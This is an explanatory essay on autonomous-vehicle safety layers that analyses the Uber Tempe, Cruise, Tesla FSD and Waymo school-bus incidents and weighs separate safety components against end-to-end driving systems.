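The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the system needed at least two of her positions to calculate that she was crossing. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.7 metres in half a second, yet each time the system gave her a new label, it was left with only one position and could not calculate her movement.

The software also had no category for crossing away from a crosswalk, and it assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near one. It could still forecast such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Arizona law forbids crossing there, but forecasting software has to account for what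 people do, including when it is illegal.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision but held back the brakes for one second. Uber had designed this pause for any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't warn the operator when the pause began. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, and was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit the woman.

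Uber worried about false alarms. If the software checked for emergencies ten times a second and was wrong once in a million checks, it would brake hard for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. Waiting one second before braking allows ten more checks, but a car going 43 miles per hour travels 19 metres in that time.

The operator was supposed to cover these gaps, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

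### The safety layer that Uber switched off

The Volvo was built with a separate safety layer, an automatic emergency braking system that used its own radar and camera to detect pedestrians and could brake if the driver didn't. Uber's system switched this layer off whenever it was driving because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module couldn't prioritize competing commands.

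Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's walk. In 17 of them, the car avoided her without having to stop completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulated system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so much of the difference came from what each system did next.

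Volvo was simulating its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The system's pedestrian protection also worked only up to 43 miles per hour, about the speed of the car that night. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

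A separate component would therefore probably have saved the woman's life or made her injuries much less severe. It was also independent, as Kim and colleagues want a guardrail to be, because it shared neither sensors nor software with the self-driving system. The conflict over the brakes was a drawback of that independence, but Uber resolved it within nine months by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system had priority.

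Uber repaired the driving software too. The new version kept an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without the pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided her. The modular design had made each of these faults possible, but it also let engineers find them in the logs and fix them one by one. An end-to-end network needn't label objects, so it could avoid the fault caused by changing labels. If it had hit her for some other reason, investigators would have had much more trouble finding out why.

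### Pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car also hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Most of the public evidence about the crash comes from investigators Cruise hired. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the state of California. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Koopman (2024) examined the crash using both reports and describes the published version of Exponent's as redacted.

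Exponent found that the car had misjudged the woman's location, which part of the car had hit her and its own position on the road, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car registered a side collision and pulled over, when it should have made an emergency stop. It briefly detected her legs but didn't track them, and it reached 7.7 miles per hour with her underneath.

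The car finally stopped because the pedestrian's body was interfering with a wheel, which caused a fault reading from a wheel-speed sensor (The Autopian, *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was*). The collision software had failed to stop the car, but a general check on its machinery did so without any information about people.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that the "Collision Detection Subsystem" could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was. The harmful movement therefore came from a component meant to make the car safer after a crash. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another vehicle, because a car stopped in traffic may cause a second accident. The right fallback can change from moment to moment within a single task, as well as between tasks such as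 carrying tea and carrying laundry.

We can only infer how a different design would have done. The label "side impact" left out the most important fact, much as "other" had in Tempe. A simple additional rule might have helped, such as staying still after any impact until the sensors have located everyone who was just in front of the car. This rule would sometimes leave cars blocking traffic after a minor bump. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent concluded that a human driver would have handled the situation better.

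Cruise staff also monitored its cars remotely. According to notes from the company's internal interviews, one of them saw and heard the impact, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them. If the notes are right, people were watching but didn't stop the car in time.

### Red lights and school zones

Tesla describes its Full Self-Driving software as an end-to-end network that turns camera images into driving commands. In privately owned cars, the driver must supervise it.

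In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million of these cars, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a car entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. NHTSA also planned to examine how the software behaves at railway crossings. A year earlier, it had opened a similar investigation after four crashes in poor visibility.

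The 2025 investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall but doesn't determine that the software is defective. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identified further deaths from partly redacted federal records. Autopilot is Tesla's older and more limited driving aid, so a count that combines it with FSD can't be used to judge the end-to-end system.

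In another complaint, a petitioner alleges that Tesla's robotaxis break speed limits in active school zones, and supplies three links to videos. The robotaxis include the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals. It began commercial service in Austin in September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). NHTSA's file on the complaint, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), dated 9 October, lists no crashes or injuries. The agency opened the file to decide whether the allegation deserves a full investigation.

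None of this shows why the software ran a red light, or whether a modular system would have stopped. A separate component could plausibly have prevented some of the six crashes, because a red light means the same thing on every trip and a map can store where the lights are. The component would need a way to detect the light's colour without relying on the same camera, since glare would affect every program using that camera.

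These cars had one separate safety component, the supervising driver, but they still crashed. Part of the explanation, according to research reviewed in the NTSB's Tempe report, is that people are poor at monitoring automated systems and detect failures less reliably when failures are rare. The driver is therefore likely to become less dependable as the software improves.

### A car that stopped for the bus and then drove on

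Waymo combines modular and end-to-end design. It describes its driving system as a large learned model that also outputs readable information about objects and roads, with a separate layer that checks the model's proposed paths.

Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes a December 2025 statement by Waymo that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That would be a reduction of about 92%, though the figure is the company's own.

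Injury figures leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts no one. Waymo made its statement while announcing a recall over cars that had repeatedly driven past school buses stopped for children. NHTSA had opened an investigation that October after a car with no safety operator passed a bus's extended stop arm. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 such incidents, according to an email from the agency to Waymo (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Michigan Public (2025) reported that in one of them, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

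Waymo's recall after school bus violations covered 3,067 cars. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, it applied to software released from 20 August 2025 until a new version came out on 5 November. The new version didn't end the violations. Education Week (2026) reported that they had continued after the recall and that the Austin district had documented 23 incidents by late January.

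*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes one of the later incidents. In Austin on the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. The car then sent a message asking a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

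In this case, the car's first response was right, but it drove on after a separate human check gave the wrong answer. An engineer could prevent this by letting the assistant make the car more cautious but never less. But a car that mistook a parked bus for an active one would then have to wait until its sensors corrected the mistake, and could block the road in the meantime.

An ordinary collision-avoidance layer would not have solved the problem, because the road ahead may be clear. The law protects children who might step out from behind the bus, so the car has to respond to the lights and stop arms before any child appears. Kim and colleagues would call this decision safety, which their action gate cannot provide alone. A designer can write the rule in a sentence, but the car has to recognise when it applies and keep obeying it until the bus has finished its stop.

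Keeping to the rule seems to have been the harder part. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The defect could make cars slow or stop for a bus and then pass it, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished updating its cars. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a car can break the rule without getting a citation.

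When someone steps in front of a car, hard braking can reduce the harm even if it can't prevent the collision. In January 2026, a pedestrian in Santa Monica emerged from behind an SUV into the path of a Waymo car. The car braked hard but hit the person, causing a minor injury, according to the federal filing copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The filing lists the car's speed as 6 miles per hour. Uber's 2018 software would have braked hard only if that could prevent the collision.

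### Two driving systems in one car

The chip company Nvidia makes the separation explicit in a design that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented in January 2026. A learned end-to-end driver and a conventional rule-based system run side by side. An evaluator gives the learned driver control of the car when it has high confidence that this driver can handle the situation safely, and otherwise gives control to the conventional system.

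This arrangement gives the car a fallback that can keep driving, which is better than stopping abruptly on a motorway. But the evaluator has to detect when the learned driver can't handle a situation, and a network can give a wrong output with high confidence. The conventional system also needs to be good at detecting people and predicting their paths, and the system that failed in Tempe was a conventional modular one.

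How much a second system adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that the learned driver misses one dangerous pedestrian in 1,000, the rule-based system misses one in 100, and either of them can brake. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same person once in

1,000 × 100 = 100,000 cases

If a learned driver misses one person in 1,000 and a second system misses one in 100, adding the second system would make the car a hundred times safer only if their errors were independent. If half of the people the learned driver misses are also invisible to the second system, perhaps because they are wearing dark clothes at night, both systems miss one person in 2,000, and the car is only twice as safe. The second system also adds false alarms.

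### Why crash rates cannot settle the question

Comparing Waymo's injury rate with Tesla's doesn't show how end-to-end design affects safety, because other differences between the two could explain the result. Waymo's cars carry laser scanners and radar, operate in selected cities and can call on remote staff. Most Teslas with Full Self-Driving rely on cameras, drive almost anywhere and have a person at the wheel who may prevent a crash or fail to.

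Serious accidents are also too rare to show which design is safer. The San Francisco crash was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If injuries happen at random, a first injury at that distance is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 1.4 million miles to one per 200 million, at 95% confidence.

Suppose that cars with one design injure a pedestrian every five million miles and cars with another do so half as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 245 million miles with each design. At two million miles a week, that would take each fleet more than two years. The software in Waymo's recall was current for only 11 weeks, so researchers would be comparing many versions of each program.

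Replaying recorded incidents with a safety component switched on and off is more informative, because the car, the street and the pedestrian stay the same. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash did roughly this. Companies could also run a new safety layer in cars already on the road, recording when it would have braked without letting it brake. This would show both its false alarms and the crashes it might have prevented, which Uber needed to know when it decided to delay braking.

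A replay becomes less reliable the further it departs from what happened. If the car brakes earlier than it did, but still within the last second before impact, the pedestrian has little time to react, so the recording is still a fair guide to her movements. If the car had slowed five seconds earlier, she might have walked faster, stopped or waved it through.
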